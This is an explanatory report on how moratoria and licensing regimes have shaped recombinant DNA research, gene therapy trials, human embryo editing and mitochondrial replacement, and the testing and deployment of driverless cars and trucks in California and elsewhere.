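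Gilbert's company, Biogen, later chose Cambridge anyway. Its managers had looked at neighbouring cities without such rules and found them unpredictable. An internal document quoted by Scheffler says that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen negotiated a revised ordinance in 1981, accepting inspections and fees but refusing to reapply for its permit every year. It opened in 1982 with the city's first recombinant DNA licence for a company, according to MIT News' *How to build a biotech renaissance*. A rival, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville and then Boston, met hostile crowds in both, and moved to Cambridge the same year. About 130 biotechnology companies now hold permits there.

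Feldman and Lowe (2008) argue in *Consensus from Controversy* that Cambridge's strict ordinance helped anchor the biotechnology industry there. The ordinance probably did reassure investors, but Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard and MIT. Genentech and others grew just as fast in California towns they had chosen partly for their lax rules. The strongest argument for the ordinance is that it made regulation predictable.

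### Reviewing gene therapy one trial at a time

The NIH guidelines dealt mainly with bacteria in laboratories. Treating patients with genes raised other questions, and Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it before anybody had settled them. In July 1980 he treated two young women, one in Jerusalem and one in Naples, for beta-thalassaemia, an inherited disorder in which the body makes too little haemoglobin. He removed some of their bone marrow, exposed the cells to haemoglobin genes and put them back.

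Cline's university had been considering an application for a similar study since 1979, and refused it later that July, asking for more animal work. Cline had told the hospitals abroad that the genes would not be recombinant, but he used recombinant ones. The treatment neither helped nor noticeably harmed the women. Cline had to resign as head of a university division. Going abroad had let him bypass his university's committee, but the NIH could still penalize him because it funded his laboratory. He lost grant money, and for three years had to accept special oversight of any federally funded research.

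The scandal and a presidential commission's 1982 report on gene splicing led NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to start reviewing human gene therapy. In 1985 it published *Points to Consider*, a list of questions that every applicant had to answer about animal results, alternative treatments, the choice of patients and their consent. The committee would not consider genetic changes that a patient's children would inherit. It discussed each proposal in public, and the NIH director made the final decision. The FDA had to agree separately.

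The first treatment to pass both reviews began on September 14, 1990. The patient was four-year-old Ashanti DeSilva, whose immune system was severely damaged because she lacked an enzyme called ADA. NIH doctors gave her back her own white blood cells with a working copy of the ADA gene. She improved, but she was also taking the enzyme as a drug, so nobody could say how much the gene therapy had contributed.

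Review accounts for only a small part of the ten years that had passed since Cline's attempt. Cline's method got genes into so few cells that it could hardly have worked. Better carriers, made from disabled retroviruses that insert genes into a cell's chromosomes, became available only in the mid-1980s. When the NIH team showed reviewers its animal data in 1987, the transferred gene still worked only weakly in monkeys. Once the team had a treatment ready to give, review took months. The same doctors had also needed about a year to get permission for a 1989 trial that inserted a gene only to track cells in cancer patients.

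Evidence from the next five years supports the same conclusion. By 1995 the committee had approved more than 100 trials, so permission was no longer scarce. An NIH panel led by Stuart Orkin and Arno Motulsky reviewed the field that year and found that no trial had clearly shown a benefit. It advised returning to basic research on better vectors, the modified viruses or other carriers that deliver the gene. In November 1996, NIH proposed cutting the committee from 25 members to 15 and changing its role (NIH 1996). From 1997 the committee still discussed novel trials in public, but only the FDA approved them.

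### The halt after Jesse Gelsinger's death

Jesse Gelsinger was 18 and had OTC deficiency, an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood. His case was mild enough to control with diet and drugs. On September 13, 1999, doctors at the University of Pennsylvania infused about 38 trillion particles of a disabled cold virus carrying the missing gene into the artery that feeds his liver. He died four days later of a massive immune reaction. Gelsinger was the 18th volunteer in a trial meant only to test safety, and a previous volunteer had tolerated a similar dose.

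The FDA halted the trial at once, and in January 2000 it halted every other trial at the university's Institute for Human Gene Therapy. FDA inspectors found that Gelsinger's ammonia level had been above the trial's limit shortly before the infusion. Earlier volunteers had suffered liver reactions that the researchers should have reported and that should have stopped the trial. The consent form also no longer mentioned that monkeys had died after high doses of a similar virus. The institute's director, James Wilson, held a stake in a company that financed the institute's work.

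NIH then asked researchers elsewhere for their records of trials with the same type of virus. They sent in 691 reports of serious adverse events, only 39 of which NIH had received on time. The case-by-case review had seemed thorough when trials began, but it had almost none of the information it needed once they were under way. This failure, which came to light only because of a death, is probably the most important thing anyone learned about during the halt.

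Afterward, sponsors had to show the FDA how they were monitoring their trials, and officials held public meetings to share safety data. Laboratories had been counting virus particles in different ways, which made doses hard to compare, so the FDA and manufacturers produced a reference standard. The gene therapists' professional society told members not to own shares in companies that paid for their trials.

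Trials at most other centres continued or restarted after checks. The Pennsylvania institute never resumed treating patients, and a 2005 settlement barred Wilson from leading human trials until 2010. The next gene therapy for OTC deficiency did not enter trials until about 2017. It used a different virus, AAV8, which Wilson's laboratory had discovered and described in 2002. The halt can't explain the 18-year gap, because other teams were free to run trials but lacked a safe enough vector.

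### The leukaemias in the French trial

In April 2000 Alain Fischer, Marina Cavazzana-Calvo and colleagues at the Necker hospital in Paris reported gene therapy's first clear success. They had treated infants born with SCID-X1, a disorder that leaves boys without a working immune system and usually kills them in infancy. They used a retrovirus to insert the missing gene into stem cells from the boys' bone marrow. Most of the boys were soon living at home.

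In 2002 a patient in a French gene therapy trial for SCID-X1 developed leukaemia, and the French authorities stopped the trial. A second case emerged at the end of the year. The FDA had already suspended three similar trials, and in January 2003 it suspended 27 more that used retroviruses in blood stem cells. Britain let its own SCID-X1 trial continue.

The French researchers found the cause within months. In both boys, the retrovirus had inserted itself beside a gene called LMO2, which can drive cancer, and switched it on. Scientists had known that this could happen but had thought it very unlikely. At the end of February 2003, the FDA's advisers recommended that doctors offer this treatment for SCID-X1 only to children without a good alternative, such as a well-matched bone marrow transplant. The FDA then let trials restart one by one, with consent forms that described the leukaemias and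 plans to check patients' blood for dangerous insertions. The halt lasted months for most of the suspended trials.

The Paris trial restarted in 2004 and stopped again in January 2005 after a third case of leukaemia. Four of the nine boys in whom the treatment had worked eventually developed the disease, and one died. One of ten boys in the British trial also developed it, and recovered.

Better consent forms could not make the vector safer, so researchers had to remove the viral DNA that was switching on neighbouring genes. A trial of the redesigned virus in SCID-X1 began around 2010. Its investigators reported in 2014 that eight of nine boys were alive, the ninth had died of an infection he already had, and none had leukaemia after one to three years. The redesign took most of a decade, far longer than the American halt. The halt was useful because it addressed a specific question that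 researchers could answer by examining patients already treated, and because the FDA then reopened trials individually. Delaying treatment could not have answered that question, since the first leukaemias appeared almost three years after treatment.

### From committee review to custom-made treatments

By the 2010s the FDA was reviewing the same trials as the committee. In December 2017 the FDA approved the first American gene therapy for an inherited disease, a treatment for a form of blindness. The following year NIH proposed to stop requiring researchers to submit their gene-transfer trials to it, saying the reports duplicated what other regulators already collected. The change took effect in 2019, ending the special review of human gene therapy 34 years after *Points to Consider*. NIH kept a smaller committee, under a new name, to advise on emerging technologies.

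A sponsor now deals mainly with the FDA and its hospital's ethics and safety committees, and may begin a trial if the FDA does not object within 30 days. That process works reasonably well for diseases with enough patients to fill a trial, but badly when a mutation occurs in one child. KJ Muldoon, born in Philadelphia in August 2024, could not clear ammonia from his blood because of a rare defect in the CPS1 gene. Doctors and companies designed a gene editor for his mutations in about six months. The FDA approved its use within a week of the application, and he received the first dose in February 2025. His condition improved, and he went home that June.

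In November 2025 the FDA's leaders described a route for such cases, the "plausible mechanism pathway", and the agency published draft guidance in February 2026. A developer has to identify the precise genetic fault, aim the treatment at it, know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the edit happened and show that patients improve. Success in several consecutive patients, each perhaps with a slightly different edit, could then support approval of the product without a conventional randomised trial. The developer would have to keep collecting data after approval.

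Slow or rare harm from a handful of custom treatments could go unnoticed for years, as it did in the Paris trial, which looked successful for more than two years before leukaemia appeared. KJ's gene editor does not insert a virus into the chromosomes, so it should not cause leukaemia in the same way, but it could alter DNA in the wrong place. Since 2006 the FDA has asked sponsors of gene therapies that insert themselves into chromosomes to follow patients for up to 15 years. For treatments made for one patient at a time, regulators will have to pool that follow-up across many small products, and they will need the prompt reporting that was missing in 1999.

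## Why is editing human embryos still blocked?

Ordinary gene therapy changes cells in one person's body. If doctors edit an embryo when it is a single cell, the change can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. The NIH committee refused to review such changes, and since December 2015 the clause in the yearly spending law has kept the FDA from considering them. A separate provision denies federal funds for editing embryos in the laboratory. Scientists may still do this research with private money, but nobody in the United States may legally use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy.

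### How the clause stops a trial

The FDA counts an edited embryo as a biological product, so a trial would need an application to the agency, as any gene therapy trial does. A trial can normally begin if the FDA doesn't respond within 30 days, so if Congress had only cut off the money for reviewing these applications, they would have taken effect unread.

The version of the clause that Congress enacted in November 2025, in U.S. Congress' *House Bill 5371* (2025), bars the FDA from spending money even to acknowledge an application for research in which someone creates or alters a human embryo to include "a heritable genetic modification". Any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30-day review period never starts and the sponsor gets no refusal to appeal.

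The House of Representatives proposed blocking embryo editing in a June 2015 bill. Reardon (2015) reported in *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing* that the bill would also have had a committee including religious experts review a forthcoming study of embryos with three genetic parents. People often call the embryo-editing clause the Aderholt Amendment, after the congressman who introduced it.

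A spending clause expires with the spending law, so Congress has to keep renewing it, and in 2019 it nearly didn't. That spring, a House subcommittee left the clause out of the next year's bill. The full committee restored it on June 4 with support from both parties, according to *What Rider?* in Biopolitical Times, whose publisher favours the clause. Roll Call's *Lawmakers put funding ban on human embryo gene editing research* (2019) reports that Nita Lowey, who chaired the committee, objected that the clause amounted to a "blanket denial" whatever the merits of the individual case, though she accepted it. Sanford Bishop, who had removed it, came to see it as a safeguard until the committees that write health law stepped in, but no such law has followed.

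The November 2025 law ran until September 30, 2026. In June 2026 the House passed its bill for the following year 213–210 (LegiScan, *US HB8646*, 2026), with the clause unchanged. Congress had not finished the full-year bills by October, so a stopgap law is funding the government until December 11 (Nonprofit Brief, *What the Continuing Resolution Means for Your Federal Grants*, 2026). Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the clause almost certainly still applies.

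The moratorium lasts only one year at a time, but it has continued for eleven years because it is part of a bill that Congress has to pass to keep the government open. It has no condition for ending, so the FDA could not consider an application even if researchers proved that embryo editing was safe.

### Mitochondrial replacement in Britain and Mexico

The same clause blocks mitochondrial replacement, even though the procedure edits no genes. Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe and sometimes fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the nucleus from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose nucleus they have removed. The child gets nearly all its DNA from its parents and its mitochondria from the donor. The FDA treats the procedure as a heritable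 modification because a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children.

The FDA had commissioned the study of three-parent embryos from the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, to help it decide about the procedure. The report concluded that trials could ethically go ahead, at first with male embryos only, because men do not pass on their mitochondria. But it appeared in February 2016, two months after the clause became law, when the FDA could no longer act on the advice.

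Britain started from a stricter law but has made an exception to it. Its fertility statute forbids placing a genetically altered embryo in a woman, though since 2008 it has let Parliament allow this for mitochondrial disease. After several scientific reviews and a public consultation, the House of Commons approved the exception in February 2015 by 382 votes to 128. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority must license the clinic and then approve each patient. It licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议* (Liu 2026), a Chinese newspaper article on the procedure's safety, reports that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in July 2025, with eight babies born in about five years. All eight were healthy at birth, and doctors found either no faulty mitochondrial DNA in them or levels unlikely to cause disease. Editing the genes in an embryo's nucleus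 for a pregnancy remains illegal in Britain.

John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, did not wait for American law to change. His patient, a Jordanian woman, had lost two children to a mitochondrial disease. Zhang's team made the embryo in New York and sent it for transfer to her womb in Mexico, which he said had no rules on the matter. Her son, born in April 2016, was the first child born from this method. In 2017 the FDA warned Zhang against marketing the procedure but did not prosecute him. The parents declined further testing of the boy's mitochondria unless he needed it medically, so doctors learned much less from his case than from the Newcastle children, whose development they are following.

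Clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas now sell mitochondrial replacement to women without mitochondrial disease as a way to rejuvenate older eggs. Prices at one clinic in Kyiv start at $7,400, according to Liu's summary of a *Nature* investigation. The evidence that the procedure helps is weak. In one study without a control group, three of six women under 36 had a baby, as did three of 19 aged 36 to 39. In another study, one of 30 participants had a baby. Mice bred to carry two kinds of mitochondrial DNA looked healthy at birth but developed heart and muscle problems as adults, and scientists worry that nobody is tracking most of the children born this way. An American licensing system could have added some properly monitored births to the eight in Britain, though it would not have closed these clinics.

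### Safety and "broad societal consensus"

Scientists stated the conditions for lifting the moratorium that Congress had left out. In December 2015, the month the clause became law, the science academies of the United States, Britain and China held a summit on gene editing in Washington, chaired by David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. The organisers called it irresponsible to start pregnancies with edited embryos until researchers had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. Neither condition had legal force, but both have shaped the debate since.

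Researchers can at least work towards the safety condition. The usual editing tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place and relies on the cell to repair the cut. It sometimes cuts in the wrong place, the repair can go wrong, and occasionally a whole chromosome disappears. It may also edit only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells to check, and those may not match the rest. A 2020 report by the American and British academies described a test that could rule out mosaicism before pregnancy as "difficult to envision", according to Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026).

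Newer tools change DNA without cutting through both strands. One recent study reduced unwanted insertions and deletions in body cells to fewer than one in 500 edits, but few researchers have tried these tools in embryos. Robin Lovell-Badge, a British biologist who helped organise the summits, told Undark that the technology is "definitely getting there". Nobody has set an error rate that would count as safe, although a regulator could set one.

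It is hard to see how anyone could certify that the consensus condition had been met, because the 2015 statement did not specify whose consensus it meant, how large a majority would be enough or who would declare it. Opinion polls can't settle the matter. In a 2020 Pew survey of 20 countries, majorities in every country approved of gene editing to treat a serious disease that a baby would have at birth, but majorities in 16 of them also called scientific research on gene editing a misuse of technology. Dutch researchers who reviewed ten years of such studies found that participants tended to be highly educated and mostly white, and that interviewers seldom asked about the values behind an answer. Debates about reproduction rarely end, and in 2023 the organisers of a later summit in London still found that public debate had not "been concluded".

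The British vote on mitochondrial replacement was a usable test. A quarter of the members who voted were against, so the result was hardly a consensus, but it produced an answer and a date. Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, defends the American clause because it has "held a line" while people discuss whether the halt should become permanent. He concedes that the discussion has a long way to go and that scientists are losing their appetite for it. Congress has given nobody the job of answering that question, whereas the residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had a specific question and a deadline.

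### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited. Kiran Musunuru, a gene-editing specialist who later helped design KJ Muldoon's treatment, called it the biggest medical story of the century so far, in Distillations' *The CRISPR Babies* (2025).

He Jiankui had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team used CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells, hoping to make the children resistant. The families had little need for this, because clinics can wash sperm to keep a father's infection from reaching the embryo. The edits also did not reproduce the natural variant known to protect people, and there were signs that they differed from cell to cell (mosaicism). A third edited child was born in 2019.

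Chinese guidelines had forbidden pregnancies from edited embryos since 2003 but set no penalty. The team forged an ethics certificate to get around the review that the guidelines required. China also barred people with HIV from fertility treatment, so other men gave blood in place of the fathers, who had HIV. Some of the doctors who transferred the embryos reportedly did not know that the team had edited them.

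A Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice in December 2019, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan, about $430,000. China then changed its criminal code, so that from 2021 anyone who implants an edited embryo can face up to seven years in prison. The World Health Organization set up an expert panel on governing the technology. He evaded the rules within China, which shows the limits of a prohibition when nobody checks compliance. The hospital's own procedures could have caught the forged certificate and the substituted blood. Another declaration against embryo editing would probably not have stopped someone who was already hiding his work.

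### Proposals for a halt with an end date

In March 2019 *Nature* published a call for a moratorium by Eric Lander, then head of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre, and 17 other scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Paul Berg, who had led the 1974 appeal. They wanted governments to pledge voluntarily not to allow any pregnancy with an edited embryo for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries for about two years, judged the use justified and found broad consensus among its own people. The proposal did not cover laboratory research or ordinary gene therapy. It improved on the 2015 statement by making each government responsible for judging consensus at home, though it did not say how they should judge it.

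The organisers of the Hong Kong summit, where He Jiankui had defended his work, had already rejected a moratorium. Again chaired by Baltimore, they asked for a "rigorous, responsible translational pathway" to clinical trials, meaning a list of what researchers must show at each stage. Developers can work through such a list, whereas under a moratorium they are only asked to wait. Supporters of the moratorium answered that planning a pathway assumes society has already agreed to embryo editing. Other opponents of the moratorium doubted that a voluntary promise would add anything in countries that already banned the practice, and feared that governments would simply extend the moratorium.

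The number of families who lose by waiting varies by region. Most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have a clinic screen their embryos and choose a healthy one. Editing matters most to couples whose embryos would all inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that editing for such couples could benefit fewer than a dozen American births a year. The 2020 academies' report estimated that up to 200 couples in India could benefit for the blood disorder beta-thalassaemia, and possibly thousands in sub-Saharan Africa for sickle cell disease. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist in Oregon, would eventually extend editing to women who produce only a few embryos. But with current methods, scientists must edit embryos before they can tell which are affected, so they would put healthy ones at risk too.

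In May 2025 the American Society of Gene & Cell Therapy, its international counterpart and the industry group Alliance for Regenerative Medicine called for a ten-year international moratorium. Their members develop treatments for existing patients, and another scandal over edited babies could damage public trust in those treatments too. In an editorial quoted by Undark, they estimated that the necessary safety research would "take much more than a decade", so their moratorium would expire before the evidence they wanted was ready. Amato thought in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. With estimates this far apart, a fixed term can't be timed to match the science, but it does force governments to look at the evidence again on a known date.

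### The companies

While scientists argued about terms, investors began funding embryo editing. Bloomberg's *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push* (2025) described Bootstrap Bio, a Californian company founded about 18 months earlier, which also hopes to enhance desirable traits. One of its founders has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a zone in Honduras with loose rules on clinical studies. Preventive, which launched in 2025 with Amato as an adviser, says it aims only to find out whether editing can safely correct serious genetic disease. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, it has considered working in the United Arab Emirates.

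The entrepreneur Cathy Tie has chosen to stay in the United States. In August 2025 she announced Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, which NPR (2025) described as the first company to say publicly that it would try to create gene-edited babies. The company lobbied to revise the spending clause but stopped work at the end of the year after its founders fell out. In March 2026 Tie launched Origin Genomics, which promised to operate only in the United States and under independent ethics review. By September it was testing its methods on cells in New York, according to *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026). It also intends to offer mitochondrial replacement if a new law allows it.

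Tie has suggested using state "Right to Try" laws, which give patients access to experimental treatments, to get around the clause, according to Biopolitical Times' *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup*. Eighteen states have passed newer versions that cover treatments made for one person with a rare disease, and Congress has a similar bill before it, Deseret News (2026) reported. This route looks weak because states can't suspend federal drug law, and legislators wrote these laws for patients who are already ill, which an embryo in a dish is not.

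Even if Congress let the clause lapse, a company might still need a patent holder's consent. The Broad Institute, which licenses CRISPR and its newer variants, told Undark that its written licences forbid using these tools to alter the human germline, the cells that pass DNA to the next generation. Such licences could keep some of the best tools out of commercial embryo editing.

In 2025 some observers expected the Trump administration, which favours both deregulation and fertility treatment, to loosen the rules. By early December 2026 Congress had not done so, and none of these companies had announced a pregnancy. The FDA can't publish a standard and judge the companies' results against it, because it isn't allowed to accept their applications. When Zhang's company asked to meet about a trial of mitochondrial replacement, the agency declined because of the clause.

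## What happened when driverless cars had to wait for rules?

A 2012 California law ordered the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to write rules for self-driving cars by January 2015. Congress has given the FDA no such order or deadline for edited embryos. The DMV met its deadline for test cars with a driver aboard but finished the rules for cars without one more than three years late.

As introduced in February 2012, California's bill would have declared driverless cars already legal and let companies run them until the state adopted rules, as Smith (2012) pointed out in *Autonomous Driving Bill Introduced in California (Plus Other State Developments)*. By September, lawmakers had reversed this and required companies to get approval first. In the same act, the Legislature found that developers had operated such cars safely on the state's roads and said it wanted to avoid interrupting their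 work.

The DMV adopted its testing rules in May 2014. A company needed $5 million of insurance or an equivalent bond, and a trained driver in the seat. A one-year permit cost $150 and covered 10 vehicles and 20 drivers, according to Autoblog (2014). The rules also brought the ban into force. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a later version of the same regulations, forbids anyone to use autonomous mode on public roads except as the law and the rules permit. The legislature's delay clause should have kept anybody from having to wait for rules, but the DMV wrote only the testing rules. From September 2014 it was illegal to run a car without a driver, and companies had no way to apply for permission.

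In December 2015, California's Department of Motor Vehicles was still drafting half of its rules for driverless cars. The draft, *Express Terms* (2015), defined an operator as someone sitting in the driver's seat and would have had independent organisations run a demonstration test of each company's cars. Google, whose prototype had no steering wheel, objected strongly. The final rules, which took effect on April 2, 2018, dropped both provisions. Companies could apply to test or deploy cars with nobody in the driver's seat, and they certified the cars themselves.

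The strict conditional ban lasted about three and a half years but probably held back very little driving. Waymo, Google's former car project, began running cars without a driver near Phoenix in late 2017, only months before California's rules took effect. In October 2018 it became the first company with a California permit to test that way, as Hawkins (2018) reported in *Waymo gets the green light to test fully driverless cars in California*. The delay may even have helped the industry, because if the DMV had finished on time, it might well have adopted something like the 2015 draft and would then have needed another full rulemaking to remove the driver's seat requirement.

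### A second permit for paying passengers

A DMV permit lets a driverless car on the road, but to charge passengers, a company also needs approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates limousines and ride-hailing. The commission created permits for paid driverless rides in November 2020, and it reviews each company's passenger safety plan.

Waymo's expansion to San Diego shows how much time the second permit can add. In November 2025 the DMV approved a much larger area, and Waymo told CBS News that it would welcome its first San Diego riders in mid-2026 if the CPUC agreed. Waymo applied to the commission on January 28, 2026, also asking to use a new type of vehicle, and the commission approved both requests on August 14 (CPUC 2026). The approval took six and a half months, even though Waymo already carried more than a million passengers a month in the state.

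These delays don't amount to a moratorium. According to a California Assembly paper, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Permit holders logged more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them without a driver. But Waymo is the only company that still has a permit to deploy, according to the paper. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the permit requirements, since building a robotaxi business also costs billions of dollars.

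### Heavy trucks

The DMV left vehicles over 10,000 pounds out of both sets of rules. Because the rules banned anything they did not permit, driverless trucks stayed illegal until 2026. The legislature had set no separate deadline for truck rules. It twice passed bills requiring a human driver in the trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024, arguing that the DMV already had the authority to regulate driverless trucks.

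Meanwhile Texas, Arizona and Michigan let trucks deliver freight with no safety driver, according to Trucking Dive, and California companies took their testing to states like these. Aurora, one of the main developers, started a driverless service between Dallas and Houston in May 2025.

California lifted its prohibition on autonomous trucks on April 28, 2026. A truck developer must now complete 500,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before it can apply to deploy, ten times the distance required for cars, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* describes a proposal under which up to 400,000 miles in each phase could come from other states. California would then rely partly on testing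 in states that allowed the trucks while it did not.

Aurora and Kodiak, another developer, received the first test permits in August, days after the Teamsters, the main truck drivers' union, sued to have the rules repealed (Popa 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). The union argues that the DMV skipped a legally required study of the economic effects and paid too little attention to other road users, according to a Sina report. If the court annuls the rules, the old prohibition would presumably return. By late September Kodiak was hauling produce between Fresno and Los Angeles for a trucking firm (Heavy Duty Trucking 2026, *Kodiak Hauls Produce in California Autonomous Truck Pilot*). It still had a safety driver behind the wheel, and no company can yet run a heavy truck in California without one.

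### Uber's week in San Francisco, and the death in Arizona

In 2016 Uber refused to apply for a California testing permit that it could easily have gotten and that 20 companies already held. On December 14 it began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee at the wheel. The DMV told it the same day to stop until it had the permit.

Uber relied on the statute's definition, which covers technology able to drive "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Uber said that its cars needed constant monitoring, so they were no more autonomous than a Tesla on Autopilot. The argument was weak, because the same law lets companies test autonomous cars only with a driver who is monitoring them. If monitoring took a car outside the definition, the testing rules would apply to no cars. Still, a definition based on what a technology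 can do lets developers argue that an unfinished product doesn't meet it yet.

On December 21 the DMV revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Uber sent them to Arizona the next day. Governor Doug Ducey had opened that state's roads to such tests by executive order in 2015, without requiring a permit like California's, and he publicly welcomed the company. Uber got a California permit in March 2017 and tested in both states.

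Just before ten at night on March 18, 2018, one of the Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe. The NTSB, which had ruled in the Pirker drone case, investigated. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not programmed it to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk, according to documents that Fortune (2019) described. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking, METRO Magazine reported.

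The operator, who had been driving for about 19 minutes, was looking at a phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It lists Uber's "inadequate safety culture" and poor supervision of its operators, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors.

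There is little evidence that Herzberg died because Uber escaped California's licensing. Uber held a California permit when the crash happened. The permit required insurance, driver training and crash reports, but nobody at the DMV examined whether the software could handle a person in the middle of the road, or how Uber checked that its operators were watching. The NTSB's recommendations support a different kind of licence. The NTSB asked Arizona to make developers submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and to have experts judge the plan before testing began. Arizona had no licensing system, but Ducey suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash.

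### Cruise

Cruise, which General Motors controlled, had every permit California required. In August 2023 the CPUC let it and Waymo charge for rides at all hours throughout San Francisco, over the objections of city officials who said robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines. Within eight days, a Cruise car had collided with a fire engine and the DMV had asked the company to halve its fleet.

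On October 2 a car with a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet, because its software had misclassified the type of collision. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise staff met the DMV the next day and did not mention the dragging. The DMV said that they had shown only the first part of the video. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate found that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor internet connection, but confirmed that they had not pointed out the dragging.

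The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24. It found the cars unsafe for public use and said the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later and never carried passengers without a driver again. General Motors stopped funding the unit in late 2024, as Police1 noted. The suspension damaged Cruise badly, but the company was losing billions and might have closed anyway.

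California's permits did not prevent the injury, and it's doubtful that any practical test would have included a person trapped under the car. The permits gave the DMV a quick penalty that a company had to take seriously, and a reason to punish incomplete answers as well as bad driving. The DMV took 22 days to use that power, longer than Arizona took with Uber, partly because it first had to find out what had happened. One serious accident each for Uber and Cruise is far too few to compare the safety of licensed and unlicensed testing.

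### States and cities that still require a driver

New York's traffic law requires drivers to keep a hand on the steering wheel, and the state has allowed tests of self-driving cars only with a licensed person in the driver's seat. In January 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed letting companies apply to run commercial pilots without a licensed person in that seat, but only outside New York City. She withdrew the plan on February 19 after talks with legislators and others, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York's Robotaxi Plan Pulled in Blow to Waymo Expansion* (2026). Waymo had a permit to test a few cars in the city with specialists at the wheel, but the permit lapsed in March.

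Boston's councillors have considered an ordinance that would bar robotaxis until the city finished a study of their effects, and would then require a human operator on board. A study can provide a way to end a moratorium if someone has to deliver it by a set date, as the residents' board did in neighboring Cambridge in 1977. The operator requirement would make Boston's study largely irrelevant, because a robotaxi with a paid driver has no business advantage over a taxi.

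Since 2012, the year of California's law, Washington, D.C., has required driverless cars to have a person ready to take over. A bill before its council would allow robotaxis but limit their number and tax them 15 cents a mile to discourage empty cars from circling (Axios, *Robotaxi growth meets a regulatory maze*).

Unions are the most effective opponents. Groups tied to the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, blocked bills in at least eight states in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026). The Teamsters say they will fight any bill unless it requires human operators and lets local communities set their own rules. Their main concern is jobs, though they also say the cars are unsafe. Bill Davis, who leads a Teamsters branch in Washington, told Axios that technology companies were trying to "steamroll cities into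 changing laws". Some opposition comes from outside labour. Uber, which depends on human drivers and now has robotaxi plans, wants laws that require networks to use both, which would slow Waymo down. A New Jersey bill would require cameras plus at least two other kinds of sensor, effectively excluding Tesla, whose cars rely on cameras alone.

Industry groups and some doctors answer that delay leads to more deaths, drawing on the RAND Corporation's 2017 estimate that waiting for nearly perfect cars could result in hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. Opponents make one fair point in reply, that most of the industry publishes too little data for anyone to judge its safety. Waymo voluntarily reports how many miles its cars drive without a human driver, but other companies do not.

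In New York, a failed bill leaves a ban in place, but where state law never mentioned a driver, companies may already be running cars on the streets. Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are trying to write local rules for cars being tested on their streets.

### Federal vehicle standards, and Britain's alternative

Federal law requires manufacturers to certify that their new cars meet federal safety standards, but not to obtain a licence, and regulators can order recalls later. Waymo's converted Jaguars comply because they still have a steering wheel and pedals, and no federal official had to approve them before they carried passengers. A car designed without those controls can't comply, and its maker needs an exemption. California requires permit applicants to certify that their cars meet the federal standards, so those standards can also block a state permit.

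The Transportation Department first exempted a driverless vehicle in February 2020, a small delivery robot made by Nuro with no room for people. General Motors had asked in January 2018 for permission to build a car without a steering wheel, and it withdrew the request in 2020 without getting a decision. It filed another in 2022 for a purpose-built robotaxi, the Origin, and shelved the vehicle in 2024 while that petition was also undecided. General Motors had no refusal to appeal, as with the European Union's unanswered crop applications.

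Even successful applicants face a cap. Zoox's limit of 2,500 vehicles is enough to run a service in a few cities but too low to justify a large factory. The House of Representatives voted in 2017 to raise the limit in stages to 100,000 a year, but the Senate never passed the bill. The department is now rewriting the standards, which would remove the need for most exemptions. The brake-pedal proposal of June 2026 is part of that work.

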